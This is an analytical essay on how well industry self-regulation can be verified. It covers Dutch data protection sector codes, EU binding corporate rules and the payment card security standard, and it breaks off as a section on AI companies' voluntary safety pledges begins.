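While negotiating the private investigators' code, the regulator's staff visited firms and applied the draft to real client files. When they found a problem that the draft did not cover, they revised it. The firms allowed this although they knew the files would probably reveal violations. Ulco van de Pol, who led the negotiations for the regulator, told Hirsch that the staff had not come to look for illegal acts and that the two sides trusted each other.

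Drafting the code also taught the companies about their own practices. Berkvens said that the banks had to reconstruct how their back offices used personal data, because they had previously paid attention only to their dealings with customers. The evidence for this, as for Swire's similar account of American banks, is largely what people in the industry said afterwards.

Richard Wishaw, another former official, thought the regulator learned most from investigating a complaint, "not by negotiating a code". He gave the example of an inquiry into the trade information bureaus, where investigators could question employees on site, read internal memos, look at the computer programs and trace who had bought information from whom. They found that lawyers and bailiffs, who had special rights to obtain personal data for their official work, were illegally passing the data to the bureaus in return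 for information that helped them collect debts. None of this had come up when the regulator negotiated the bureaus' code.

Negotiating a code seems to have been a good way for the regulator to learn how an industry's ordinary work fitted the law, but a poor way to learn what its members were hiding. A trade association has no reason to mention an illegal trade that the draft does not touch, and may not know of it. The private investigators did open their files, but on the understanding that the regulator was testing the draft and not the firms.

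### The duty to tell innocent employees

The Act required companies to notify people when collecting data about them. Private investigators could not stay in business if they gave notice beforehand, so the code sensibly allowed them to give it after the investigation. The firms wanted more leeway, because employers often hired them to investigate employees who turned out to be innocent, and then preferred that those employees never find out.

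The regulator refused to drop the duty in these cases, but it agreed that the investigator did not have to inform the employee if the employer gave proof of having done so. The code left the duty to the one party that wanted to avoid it, and did not require anyone to check that the proof was accurate. Van de Pol told Hirsch that the regulator had been aware of this: "I always knew that it was a very weak point."

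After a series of complaints, the Ministry of Justice commissioned a study of whether firms followed the code, the only in-depth evaluation of compliance with a Dutch sector code that Hirsch knew of. (His text dates it to 2004, but his notes cite a report of October 2007, which is more plausible because the regulator approved the code only in January 2004.) Firms regularly complied with some rules. But they broke the rule requiring the least intrusive method in more than half of their cases, and the rules requiring that at least two investigators conduct each interview and that it be taped in nearly two thirds. Compliance with the duty to notify innocent employees was particularly poor. The researchers gave the same reason that firms had raised in the negotiations, which was that employers did not want to damage their relationship with those employees. Some firms also did not follow the code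 strictly because they thought nobody would catch them.

The industry association had persuaded the ministry to make the code a condition of an investigator's licence, so it also bound firms outside the association. Hirsch's source for this is the 2004 text of the code, so the condition was probably in force when the researchers did their work. If so, much of the industry's conduct did not match a code that the industry had written, the regulator had approved and the law made compulsory. The clause the firms had fought over was one of those they went on to break. One industry is too little evidence for a general rule, but someone with limited time to check compliance could reasonably start with the clauses on which an industry won a concession.

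The regulator sometimes refused to give way. It insisted that trade information bureaus get a person's consent before asking their landlord or employer about them. The bureaus believed this would ruin their debt collection service, and the negotiations broke down. Their code expired in 2008, and the regulator approved a new one in 2011.

### Who checked whether companies followed the codes

The regulator had fewer than 100 people for the whole Dutch economy and could not impose significant fines. In its 2007 annual report, it admitted that its enforcement had fallen short, and it promised more inspections. A former official told Hirsch that the regulator was still too small to do more than react.

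Trade associations did act against rogue members. Companies that cared about their sector's reputation wanted to be rid of what one representative called "cowboys". The direct marketers' association expelled a member that had shared personal data with a third party, and explained why in a press release. The regulator once found that a trade information bureau had broken the Act, but withheld its name as a reward for cooperating. The bureaus' association sued to get the name so that it could expel the firm, and lost. The association then identified the firm itself and pressed it to leave.

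Associations showed much less interest in checking their established members. Most waited for complaints, and few came, unsurprisingly, since people rarely know what a company does with their data. The bureaus' association had received six complaints since 2003. The bankers' association's lawyer said of compliance, "we don't know", and the association could not take formal action against a member that broke the code.

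Banks and insurers were supposed to check their own compliance. The 2003 code required an audit every year, but the 2010 version let each institution decide how and how often to audit its business units. The insurers' association, the Verbond van Verzekeraars, supplied a questionnaire to help insurers, the *(Zelf)evaluatie Gedragscode Verwerking Persoonsgegevens Financiële Instellingen*, which each was to extend and adapt to its own business. A conscientious company could learn a lot from checking itself, but outsiders would see the results only if the company published them.

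The private investigators went further after the ministry's report damaged their reputation. Their association began to require every member to hire an independent auditor every three years, though Hirsch also calls the audits annual. Firms that passed could display a quality mark, and firms that failed risked losing their membership. The programme was too new in 2010 for anyone to have measured its effect.

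### A yardstick for courts

The codes did not bind the courts, but some courts relied on them. In 2007 a court in Zutphen heard the case of a man who had made an insurance claim for an injury. The insurer's private investigators had driven past his home every three hours for four days and seen him doing things he said he could not do. He argued that this violated his privacy. The court consulted the investigators' code, which generally permitted observation from a public place unless it was "lengthy and systematic", and decided that these observations did not meet that description. Largely for this reason, it held that the investigators had not infringed his rights under the Act.

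Courts also influenced the industry's rules. They had required "concrete indications" of wrongdoing before anyone secretly observed a person, and in 2009 the industry added that test to its rule on hidden cameras. The investigators' code did not cover insurers, but some adopted it for their own staff because they expected courts to view investigations that followed it more favorably.

The investigators' code had therefore become a de facto standard well beyond the firms that wrote it. If the ministry's report dates from 2007, this happened in the same year that researchers found those firms were breaking several of the code's rules most of the time.

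### What Hirsch recommended

Hirsch concluded that the United States should try codes, with changes. Most importantly, he proposed requiring independent audits, since neither the regulator nor the associations could be relied on to monitor compliance. The evidence for audits was thin, because it came from the investigators' new programme, in which the association trained the auditors and the firms paid them. An auditor could also have passed a firm that held an employer's written assurance that an innocent employee had been told, even if the assurance was false.

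He also wanted consumer and privacy groups to take part in the drafting. Dutch officials warned him that if such groups were in the room, companies would stop sharing information or would make their deals by telephone beforehand. He therefore favoured a Dutch lawyer's suggestion that industry and government first write a tentative draft, and that the groups then comment on it before the formal consultation. The groups would have no veto, but they could go to the press if the draft was one-sided. He proposed that the parties continue meeting after a code was approved, to keep it up to date.

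The codes also raised worries about competition. The pharmaceutical companies' code was stricter than the Act, and a commissioner came to suspect that the extra strictness was meant to keep foreign companies out. Hirsch suggested that smaller and newer companies help draft codes and that competition officials review them.

Hirsch would have kept the Dutch practice of writing each code for one sector and having it cover every requirement of the statute. He also urged Congress to pass a general privacy law first, because he doubted that companies would spend years clarifying a law that did not exist. None of the three American bills became law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rests on a statute, as the Dutch codes do.

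### Sector codes under the GDPR

The Dutch law of 1989 was the model for the article on codes in the 1995 directive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, devotes two articles to codes. Article 40 lets associations draft codes and submit them to the national regulator. Article 41 provides for a body to monitor the members, which Hirsch had found missing. The regulator must accredit this body, which can suspend or exclude a company that breaks the code. Companies get less in return than they did under the old Dutch system, because following an approved code counts only as evidence of compliance.

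Vander Maelen (2020), in *From opt-in to obligation?*, describes this as a "hardening" of what used to be soft law. He expects monitoring bodies to handle complaints faster than courts could. He also repeats the argument that companies and regulators can revise codes faster than legislators can amend laws, but the Dutch experience does not support this.

The GDPR led banks and insurers to stop sharing a data protection code. The Dutch law firm VBK reports in *Nieuwe gedragscode Verwerking Persoonsgegevens Verzekeraars* that the insurers' association had the joint code rewritten for insurers alone so that the rules could be more concrete. The new code is dated 20 June 2018.

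The regulator had not approved the code by the summer of 2020. On 27 August 2020 it announced its first approval of a Dutch code under the GDPR, for one from the information technology industry, as National Law Review's *Dutch Data Protection Authority approves Code of Conduct for Data Processors* (2020) reports. This Data Pro Code is for companies that process data on behalf of others. They fill in a standard statement that tells customers how they secure the data, what certificates they hold and how long they keep the data. They must also accept an independent assessment, and certified companies are listed in a public register. The industry had applied on 6 November 2018, according to the regulator's decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit inzake de verklaring omtrent Gedragscode Data Pro Code van Nederland ICT* (2021), so approval took almost 22 months. Even then, the criteria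 for the monitoring body were still before the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators.

The insurers' code was nevertheless in use, and the clearest evidence comes from Kifid, the complaints body for financial services. In June 2019 Kifid ruled on a dispute over a stolen car, in which the insurer had refused to pay and had registered the customer's data. The ruling, *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2019-386* (2019), still has provisions of the 2010 code attached, although that code's five-year approval would have expired in 2015 unless renewed. The customer had complained in December 2017, before the GDPR applied. In August 2021 Kifid rejected a claim against the insurer Nationale-Nederlanden. That ruling, *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2021-0749* (2021), has the 2018 code attached,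 along with the 2013 version of the protocol on fraud warnings.

The Verbond van Verzekeraars issued another edition of its code, *Gedragscode Verwerking Persoonsgegevens Verzekeraars* (2024), and customers now base arguments on the code. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0146* (2026), a consumer wanted an insurer to delete its registration of her data or shorten its duration, arguing that nothing had happened that counted as an "event" under Article 10 of the insurers' code.

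Customers can discover a registration on their own, for instance when another insurer rejects their application, but they rarely get such a sign when their payment data is used for marketing. Kifid's rulings therefore show a good deal about how insurers apply one part of their code and very little about the rest.

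## Binding corporate rules for personal data

The trade associations behind the Dutch codes often did not know whether their members complied. A single corporate group is better placed to find out, because its head office can give orders to its subsidiaries. European law lets such a group write its own data protection rules and submit them to a regulator for approval.

Binding corporate rules (BCRs) exist because the EU restricts exports of personal data. A company may send data outside the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) without further safeguards only if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects personal data adequately. Otherwise the company generally needs a safeguard, even when it is sending the data to its own subsidiary.

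A corporate group can transfer personal data under contracts between the exporting and importing companies, but these become unwieldy when the group has hundreds of subsidiaries. Hirsch's *In Search of the Holy Grail* (2013) gives the example of a technology company with support centres in India, Costa Rica and Bucharest. When a customer makes contact, an algorithm picks a centre using factors such as the time of day and opens the customer's file to it, so nobody can predict which data will go where. Under binding corporate rules (BCRs), every company in the group accepts the same rules, and the data can move among them.

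Binding corporate rules do not cover transfers to companies outside the group, and a group that follows them must still obey the rest of data protection law, in Europe and elsewhere.

### What Article 47 requires

European regulators devised binding corporate rules (BCRs) in 2003, under a directive that did not mention them. The GDPR later covered them in Article 47. BCRs must legally bind every member of the group and its employees, and must give enforceable rights to the people whose data the group transfers. A French employee whose personnel file is sent to a subsidiary in Manila can complain to a regulator or go to court in Europe, although she never signed the group's agreement.

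She also needs someone in the EU whom she can sue. A group company there must accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU. A group with its headquarters elsewhere has to delegate this responsibility to an EU subsidiary. That subsidiary escapes liability only if it proves that the foreign member was not responsible for the damage, so the employee does not have to show what happened abroad. A code for frontier AI developers with subsidiaries in several countries could copy this rule almost unchanged.

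The group must also train staff who regularly handle personal data, run a complaints procedure, appoint someone to monitor compliance, and audit its compliance and correct the problems it finds. Under Article 47, the audit results go to the person who monitors compliance and to the parent company's board. The regulator can obtain them on request, but the public has no right to see them.

### How a group gets its rules approved

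The GDPR does not specify how national regulators should cooperate before an application reaches the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), so the regulators wrote their own procedure. The EDPB adopted the current version in March 2025 (EDPB, 2025).

The group begins by proposing a lead authority. The location of the group's European headquarters matters most, but the group can also cite where it makes decisions about data or which country most of its data exports leave from. The regulators may choose a different lead, for instance because the proposed one is too busy. Other authorities have two weeks to object, or four if one of them asks for more time, and those that don't respond are taken to agree.

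The lead authority then reviews the draft and exchanges comments and revisions with the group until it is satisfied. Next it sends the draft to one or two other authorities for co-review, normally two if the group exports data from 14 or more member states. If they don't respond within a month, the lead assumes they agree. The draft then goes to all the other authorities, which also have at most a month to respond before the lead assumes they agree. If a dispute persists, the authorities can hold a "BCR session" to decide together what to demand of the group.

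Once the text is final, the lead submits a draft decision to the EDPB for an opinion. The team that drafts the opinion includes one of the co-reviewers and an authority that took no part in the co-review. The opinion is formally non-binding, but a lead that wants to disregard it must say so within two weeks. Another authority or the Commission can then refer the matter back to the EDPB, which can issue a binding decision. Usually the group will make the changes the EDPB wants. The lead then approves the rules in a national decision, and no other regulator in the EU has to authorise the transfers separately.

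These steps all concern drafts and comments on drafts, and none requires an authority to visit the company or sample its records, as the Dutch regulator's staff did when they tried out the private investigators' code on real client files. Approval therefore means that the rules would protect people's data if the group followed them. Companies sometimes claim more. Fiserv, an American payments company, writes in its *Binding Corporate Rules* that the approval demonstrates that it has implemented "a consistent set of robust privacy practices worldwide". The procedure shows only that Fiserv has adopted rules that call for such practices.

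### Which groups have them

The EDPB keeps a public register of approved BCRs. In 2026 its Maltese page, *Regoli Korporattivi Vinkolanti*, had 254 entries for a smaller number of groups, because some appear twice. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use data, and a processor handles data on someone else's instructions. A group can have BCRs for either role, and the consulting company Accenture has an entry for each.

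Several large banks are in the register. ABN AMRO, ING and Rabobank all have controller BCRs that cover clients as well as employees. JPMorgan Chase's entry dates from 2010 and names the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which includes Frankfurt. The EDPB's entry for BNP Paribas lists employees and "other third parties" but not clients. A customer who knew only that the bank had BCRs might wrongly assume that they covered her account data.

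The register has its own weaknesses as evidence. The EDPB warns on its English page, *Binding Corporate Rules*, that the register is for information only and depends on what companies report to their regulators.

According to the European Commission's *What are binding corporate rules?*, approvals from before the GDPR remain valid until a regulator amends, replaces or repeals them. BCRs do not expire after five years as the Dutch codes did, but regulators expect groups to revise them. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB wants companies with existing controller BCRs to bring them into line with its newer recommendations, which ask for more detail and deal with foreign governments' access to data. In January 2026 the EDPB published draft recommendations on processor BCRs for consultation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Board published draft Recommendations 1/2026*,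 2026). Asking groups to revise their rules is probably a better way to keep them current than waiting for them to lapse.

### What Mastercard's rules reveal

The BCRs that Mastercard (2025) publishes run to 116 pages, about half for the EEA and half for the United Kingdom. The EEA rules date from 2017 and were last updated in July 2025. They are much more informative about the company's data than an American bank's two-page notice. A long table sets out what data Mastercard handles, for what purpose and in which role.

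| Activity | Mastercard's role | Examples of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising, clearing and settling payments | Processor | Account number, date, time and amount, merchant's name and location |
| Supporting banks that issue cards or serve merchants | Processor | The same transaction data, plus name, address, date of birth, gender or government ID when provided |
| Preventing and resolving disputes | Controller or processor | Transaction data, contact details, information about the device, items purchased |
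| Open banking (links between a customer's bank account and other financial services) | Controller or processor | Account and payment data, usernames, passwords, IP addresses |

According to the introduction to the table, Mastercard does not receive a cardholder's name or details of what the cardholder bought when it processes a payment, except where the table indicates otherwise. The table then includes names among the data for card registration and purchased items among the data for disputes. These exceptions are consistent with the introduction, but anyone who reads only the introduction could be misled. Similarly, Mastercard keeps loyalty programme data apart from payment data unless a programme's privacy notice provides otherwise, so a cardholder who wants to know whether the company combines the two has to find that notice as well.

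Mastercard's rules also specify who is responsible for compliance. An appendix of more than 20 pages lists every group company that has signed the intra-group agreement. Employees must follow the rules under their employment contracts and a code of conduct that they recommit to every year. The chief privacy officer reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive. Mastercard Europe, in Waterloo, Belgium, accepts liability for breaches by other Mastercard companies inside or outside the EEA. This goes further than Article 47, which requires such liability only for breaches by members outside the EU.

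Much of the evidence about whether Mastercard follows these rules stays inside the company. Employees have their own version on the intranet, and job applicants and former employees can request a copy by email. The published document's table of contents lists neither the intra-group agreement nor any audit results. In the section on control and audit, which is about a page long, Mastercard promises internal and external reviews but does not say how many subsidiaries the auditors visited last year or what they found.

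Some of this secrecy is a choice. Fiserv has published the agreement that binds its companies, the *Binding Intra-Group Controller EU BCR Membership Agreement*. Audit reports are harder to publish, since they may describe security weaknesses or name employees, but a group could still disclose how many audits it carried out and how many problems it corrected.

### The French regulator's questionnaires

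France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, offers two tools that help corporate groups check their binding corporate rules. Before applying for approval, a group can use the self-assessment, CNIL's *BCRs*, to compare its project with Article 47 and the EDPB's guidance. In August 2024 the CNIL added a tool for groups that already have approval. CNIL's *Binding Corporate Rules (BCR)* (2024) describes three stages, in which the group's data protection officer selects subsidiaries, the subsidiaries fill in a questionnaire, and the officer uses their answers to complete another one for the whole group.

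CNIL's *BCR monitoring* (2024) contains a questionnaire with 28 questions for subsidiaries, many of them about verifiable conduct. A subsidiary must attach the document by which it joined the BCRs. It reports what share of its employees received training and whether this matched the plan, how many audits there were, whether the auditors were internal or external, and whether corrections followed. It gives the number of complaints and how long they took to resolve. It also states whether it has ever disciplined an employee for breaking the rules and whether anyone has ever invoked the liability clause.

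Some subsidiaries are in countries whose laws might undermine the rules, for example by giving the authorities broad access to data. The group must assess those laws before it transfers anything, and add safeguards if necessary. Perhaps the CNIL's most revealing question is whether the group stopped transfers where adequate safeguards were impossible, since answering "no" would come close to admitting that it had broken its rules.

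The group officer's questionnaire has 33 questions, several of which concern what head office knows. The CNIL asks whether the officer receives audit results, the number of data breaches and reports of foreign governments' requests for data. One possible answer on the average time taken to handle a complaint is "Feedback process to be created", so the CNIL evidently thought that the officer in charge of a group's approved rules might not know how its subsidiaries handled complaints.

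Outsiders don't see the answers, because they go to the group's own officer and the CNIL does not ask for a copy. The group chooses which subsidiaries to question and may delete or rewrite any question. Subsidiaries' data protection staff report on matters that are largely their own responsibility, and one person may answer for a whole region. Subsidiaries may well be franker when they don't expect publication. But if all groups asked the same ten or so core questions and totals for each group were published, outsiders could compare groups, as the standard notice let them compare American banks.

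### How much BCRs reveal about practice

Binding corporate rules are better evidence of practice than most corporate policies. They describe one group's data, companies and reporting lines, whereas a sector code describes what its members may do. People outside the group can enforce them, and a group company in the EU is liable if a subsidiary outside the EU breaks them. The group therefore has good reason to train its staff and find its own mistakes.

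A good reason to comply is not evidence of compliance, as the case of the Dutch private investigators showed. For BCRs the best evidence would be the audits, but these are also mostly internal. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, groups bring in external auditors only "in some cases". In its questionnaire, the CNIL also accepts a check by the subsidiary's own internal control department.

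Hirsch objected to writing codes for individual firms. Only the largest companies can afford to draft a code and negotiate it with regulators, and the 2013 list of companies with BCRs had only 39 names, including American Express, Citigroup and Shell. If drafting became cheap enough for many more firms, he argued, regulators would struggle to review all the codes, and privacy groups, which have even less money, could not keep track of them.

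The register has grown several times over since then, but both of his worries still seem justified. A few hundred entries are a small fraction of the companies that send data abroad. Silence counts as agreement, which suggests that regulators do not expect every authority to study every draft. The approval procedure has no stage for public comment, whereas Dutch law gave outsiders six weeks to comment. His concern that some companies might negotiate easier terms than others has become less serious, because co-review and the EDPB's opinion make it difficult for a group to get lenient terms from one friendly regulator.

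Hirsch preferred sector codes because small firms could share the cost and because there are far fewer sectors than companies, so even the small Dutch regulator could handle them. But his research on the Dutch codes shows that outsiders can read a sector code more easily than they can monitor compliance with it. Under BCRs, a multinational's head office can at least order a subsidiary to answer a questionnaire. A bank's BCRs are the better source on what that bank does with data, while a sector code is more useful for working out what a court or regulator might expect of any bank.

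A regulator's finding that a group had broken its BCRs would show more than the text does. The EDPB's register lists approvals and links to the decisions that granted them, but has no field for violations. A lack of published findings would be weak evidence that groups comply, because, as with the Dutch codes, few people learn enough to complain. BCRs also repeat many of the GDPR's requirements, so a regulator could penalise the same conduct under the GDPR without mentioning the BCRs. The groups should know more, at least those that use the CNIL's tool, because both questionnaires include a question about whether anyone has ever invoked the liability clause.

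## The payment card industry's security standard

Companies that handle payment cards have to show at least once a year that they follow their industry's security rules, which the card networks wrote and impose by contract. No statute backed the rules when they began. By contrast, regulators who approve binding corporate rules study the text but seldom learn whether the corporate group follows it.

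The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. At the end of 2025 the Council had 15 standards and an advisory board of 64 organisations, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

PCI DSS is far more detailed than any of the data protection codes. The version in force from 2019 to 2024 had 12 broad requirements, divided into 252 controls and 440 test procedures, by the count in Verizon's *State of compliance*. For example, a company must keep an inventory of the systems that handle card data and delete a card's security code once the bank has authorised the payment. A company with a legitimate technical or business reason for missing a requirement can use a substitute, called a compensating control. The Council also revises the standard more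 regularly than the Dutch associations revised their codes. It published version 4.0 in March 2022 and gave companies until March 2025 to meet 51 of the new requirements, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

### A chain of contracts

The PCI Security Standards Council trains assessors but does not enforce the standard, according to its *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC* (2013). Each card network decides who must prove compliance and what the penalties are. A network has no contract with a corner shop, so it enforces its rules on the acquiring bank that processes the shop's card payments, and the bank enforces them on the shop.

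The acquiring bank fines merchants that fail to comply, as Help Net Security's *Understanding PCI compliance fines* explains. Neither the Council nor the banks publish a scale of fines. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry sources that put them between $5,000 and $100,000 a month. A merchant must also submit compliance reports to keep its account with the bank, and losing the ability to take cards would hurt most shops more than a fine.

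Cardholders are not parties to these contracts and cannot enforce PCI DSS when their card numbers leak. Binding corporate rules, by contrast, let employees enforce rules they never signed when their files are sent abroad.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the usual levels of checking, which depend on how many card transactions a merchant handles each year. A merchant with more than six million needs an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, who works for a firm the Council has approved. The assessor examines network and database settings and interviews employees. Merchants with between one and six million may also need an audit, depending on the card network. All other merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security and must pass a quarterly scan, in which an approved vendor probes their systems over the internet.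 Most online shops are small, so their compliance usually rests on their own answers and a scan that found nothing disqualifying.

### Between one assessment and the next

An annual assessment shows that a company could demonstrate compliance when it was assessed, for the sites and systems the assessor sampled. The best evidence on the rest of the year comes from Verizon, a telecommunications company with a large security consulting business. It has published compliance figures since 2010, and its *2024 Payment Security Report* includes a series from 2015 to 2023.

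The figures come from interim assessments, which assessors carry out some months before the annual one. Verizon counts an organisation as fully compliant if the draft report finds every applicable control in place. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier annual assessment, so most of those that were not fully compliant had let at least one control lapse since then. The "control gap" is the average share of required controls that were missing.

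| Year | Fully compliant at interim assessment | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Earlier figures were lower still. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reported that only 11.1% of companies complied fully in 2013, up 3.6 percentage points on 2012. Verizon (2015) announced that nearly 80% had failed in the following edition. A Verizon manager said the 2013 figure came from a "first assessment", so it may not be comparable with the later ones.

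The year-to-year changes deserve little weight. Verizon's 2020 figure rests on 173 assessment reports, of which 75 were fully compliant. Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance* (2022) attributes that year's jump largely to a bigger share of data from the Asia-Pacific region, where compliance was much higher. For 2022 and 2023, Verizon gives only the number of requirements assessed, 15,680 and 29,120. If each report covered 448 requirements, as in 2020, these totals correspond to exactly 35 reports for 2022 and 65 for 2023. The 32.4% for 2022 would then represent about 11 organisations, and the 14.3% for 2023 about nine. Verizon calls the 2021 results unreliable and blames the fall in 2023 partly on the work of moving to version 4.0. It does not know what share of the world's assessments it sees.

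Full compliance is also a severe test, because an organisation fails if it misses one control out of hundreds. The average organisation in 2023 had more than 95% of its controls in place. The lapses are fairly predictable. That year, 90.5% of organisations met every control for encrypting card data in transit, which mostly has to be set up properly and left running. Only 47.6% met every control for regularly testing their systems and networks, which has had the lowest compliance of any requirement for more than ten years. Over a quarter lacked a proper inventory of the systems they were supposed to protect.

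Verizon profits from the conclusion that companies need help between assessments. *Beyond PCI*, a presentation by one of its managers, Breat, advertises more than 450 consultants and 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012, and much of the 2024 report explains Verizon's methods for running a compliance programme. The other five firms that supplied data for that edition are also assessors. This commercial interest is more reason to distrust the advice than the numbers, because the numbers come from reports written for paying clients, who would rather pass. Every edition has found that a large share of companies that pass do not stay compliant.

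Park and Hastings use the 2022 figure to argue that PCI DSS does much worse than the law. They estimate compliance at 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and 87% for the GDPR, but they base both estimates on penalties, not on checks of what organisations did. They divided the number of penalties by the number of organisations covered, multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one, so a law under which nobody was penalised would score 100%. PCI DSS looks worse partly because it is the only one of the three that they judged by assessors' findings.

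None of the data protection cases has repeated measurements of compliance like Verizon's. Researchers studied American banks' notices several times, but they compared what the banks wrote, and the only thorough study of compliance with a Dutch code covered one industry once. Compliance with PCI DSS is easier to measure because its rules are specific enough for different assessors to apply the same test procedures. A Dutch insurer that set its own storage period would be unlikely to fail an audit of it. Merchants submit to the checks because the acquiring bank can fine them or close their accounts, whereas the Dutch bankers' association could not take formal action against its members.

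### Heartland's certificate

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States when it announced on 20 January 2009 that hackers had broken into its systems. It had passed its latest PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (DataBreaches.net, 2009), Heartland said that assessors had certified it in each of the past five years without any sign of major problems. It also said that nothing significant had changed between the April certificate and May 2008, when the intrusion into its payment system began.

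Visa disagreed. In a speech quoted in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (2009), Richey, a Visa executive, accepted that Heartland had validated its compliance but blamed the breach on "the lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance." Visa took Heartland off its public list of compliant companies. Electronic Payments International reported that Visa let Heartland continue to process payments under special controls, with two years' probation to follow once an assessor had recertified it.

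Heartland cited the short interval in its defence, but the interval also casts doubt on the certificate. If nothing significant changed in those weeks, either Heartland was compliant on both dates and the standard did not keep the hackers out, or it was non-compliant on both and its assessor missed the problem. Visa's account can be right only if Heartland fell out of compliance almost as soon as the assessor left.

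The federal indictment of the hacker Albert Gonzalez in August 2009 makes Visa's account harder to believe. It dated the attack on Heartland's corporate network to about 26 December 2007, four months before the certificate, and put the theft at more than 130 million card numbers. The hackers used SQL injection, typing database commands into a website's input fields so that the database ran them. An assessment covers the systems that handle card data and those connected to them, so the assessor may have treated the corporate network as separate, but the hackers still got from it to the card data. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) reports that Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, led a workshop on the breach in August 2009. Carr told the magazine *CSO* that the assessors' audits had been worthless, though he had an obvious interest in blaming them.

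Visa went beyond the Heartland case and asserted that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of a breach. Dissent (2009), who writes DataBreaches.net under that pseudonym, passed on the claim and pointed to criticism of it. The claim is almost impossible to disprove, since Visa could conclude after any breach that the company must have slipped. An investigator who already knows how the thieves got in and has 252 controls to check will nearly always find one missing. Visa also had an interest in making the claim, because a breach at a compliant company would have reflected badly on the standard.

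Still, the claim is probably partly true. Verizon announced in 2017 that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time, and that they did worse than others on ten of the twelve requirements. More than half of the organisations Verizon assessed in 2016 had passed their interim assessment, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Some of it must come from investigators looking harder than assessors do, and nobody has separated that effect from real differences in compliance.

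By the middle of 2009 an assessor had recertified Heartland and Visa had put it back on the list. Electronic Payments International reported that MasterCard fined the company for allegedly failing to respond properly when it discovered the breach, and that Heartland called the fine "illegal". In January 2010 Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, according to Visa (2010). A merchant paying the highest monthly fine that Park and Hastings cite would take fifty years to reach that amount. The contract penalty for neglecting the standard is therefore small unless a breach follows, in which case it can be very large.

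### State laws and the FTC

Several American states have turned parts of the private standard into law. A 2007 Minnesota statute forbids merchants to keep security codes, PINs and magnetic stripe data after a transaction, much as PCI DSS does, and lets banks recover their costs from a merchant that breaks the rule and suffers a breach. After hackers took 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, banks sued under this statute, and in 2014 a federal court allowed the claim to proceed. Rahaman and colleagues note that Target, too, had been marked as compliant.

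Nevada went further in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, so the Council in effect amends Nevada law whenever it publishes a new version. A business that complies is not liable for damages after a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

Washington's 2010 statute settles the question that Visa and Heartland had argued about. A company does not have to reimburse banks for replacing cards if it passed an annual assessment within the year before the breach, and nobody can revoke the assessment afterwards for this purpose. Heartland's certificate would have qualified. The rule gives companies a good reason to be assessed but a weaker one to stay compliant between assessments.

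The FTC treats the standard as evidence of reasonable security. Its December 2015 settlement with the hotel company Wyndham, which followed a series of breaches, required annual assessments of the company's card security against PCI DSS. The same month LifeLock, which sells protection against identity theft, agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included poor data security. One commissioner dissented, partly because LifeLock had a PCI DSS certificate. The majority answered that a certificate was an important consideration but did not settle whether a company's security was reasonable. That position is close to Learned Hand's view of industry custom, and it avoids the weakness of Washington's rule.

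### Who pays the assessor

A company chooses and pays the assessor that decides whether it passes, so a strict assessor may lose the client to a more lenient one. Park and Hastings point out that an acquiring bank also risks losing a merchant's business if it punishes the merchant severely. They propose an independent supervisor that would publish which companies comply.

Defenders of the system can reply that the Council qualifies assessors and can remove them, and that assessors can be sued for careless certification. Merrick Bank sued the assessor Savvis over its certification of CardSystems, a processor that hackers later breached. Verizon's figures also support the defence slightly, since they consist of failures that assessors reported about their own clients. But an interim failure has almost no consequences for the client, who still has time to fix the problem. Nearly all of these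 companies had passed an annual assessment before. Perhaps they repaired what the assessors found, as the system intends, or perhaps the assessors were less demanding in the annual assessment. Verizon's data don't show which.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the remote scans directly. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside, and bought scans from six commercial services for about $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None of the approved vendors detected SQL injection, the method used against Heartland, perhaps partly because a thorough test can disrupt a live website. That does not explain why some services certified the shop even after finding a database open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure.

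Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shopping websites with a less intrusive tool of their own and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. On-site audits may well be better, but the researchers could not test them without an assessor's cooperation.

By then the FTC had evidently taken the objection seriously. Its settlement with Wyndham required an independent assessor with no conflicts of interest, though Wyndham would still pay the assessor. In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessment firms, including Verizon, to explain how they worked, how often they refused to certify a client, and how far clients could influence the result. No public report seems to have followed, so outsiders still do not know how often a paying client fails its final assessment. The same figure would be useful for audits of AI developers.

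## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, AI developers began making public safety promises to the White House that no contract or regulator enforced. Breaking them carried no penalty as definite as those in the card industry, where a shop that neglects the security standard risks fines and eventually the loss of its card account.

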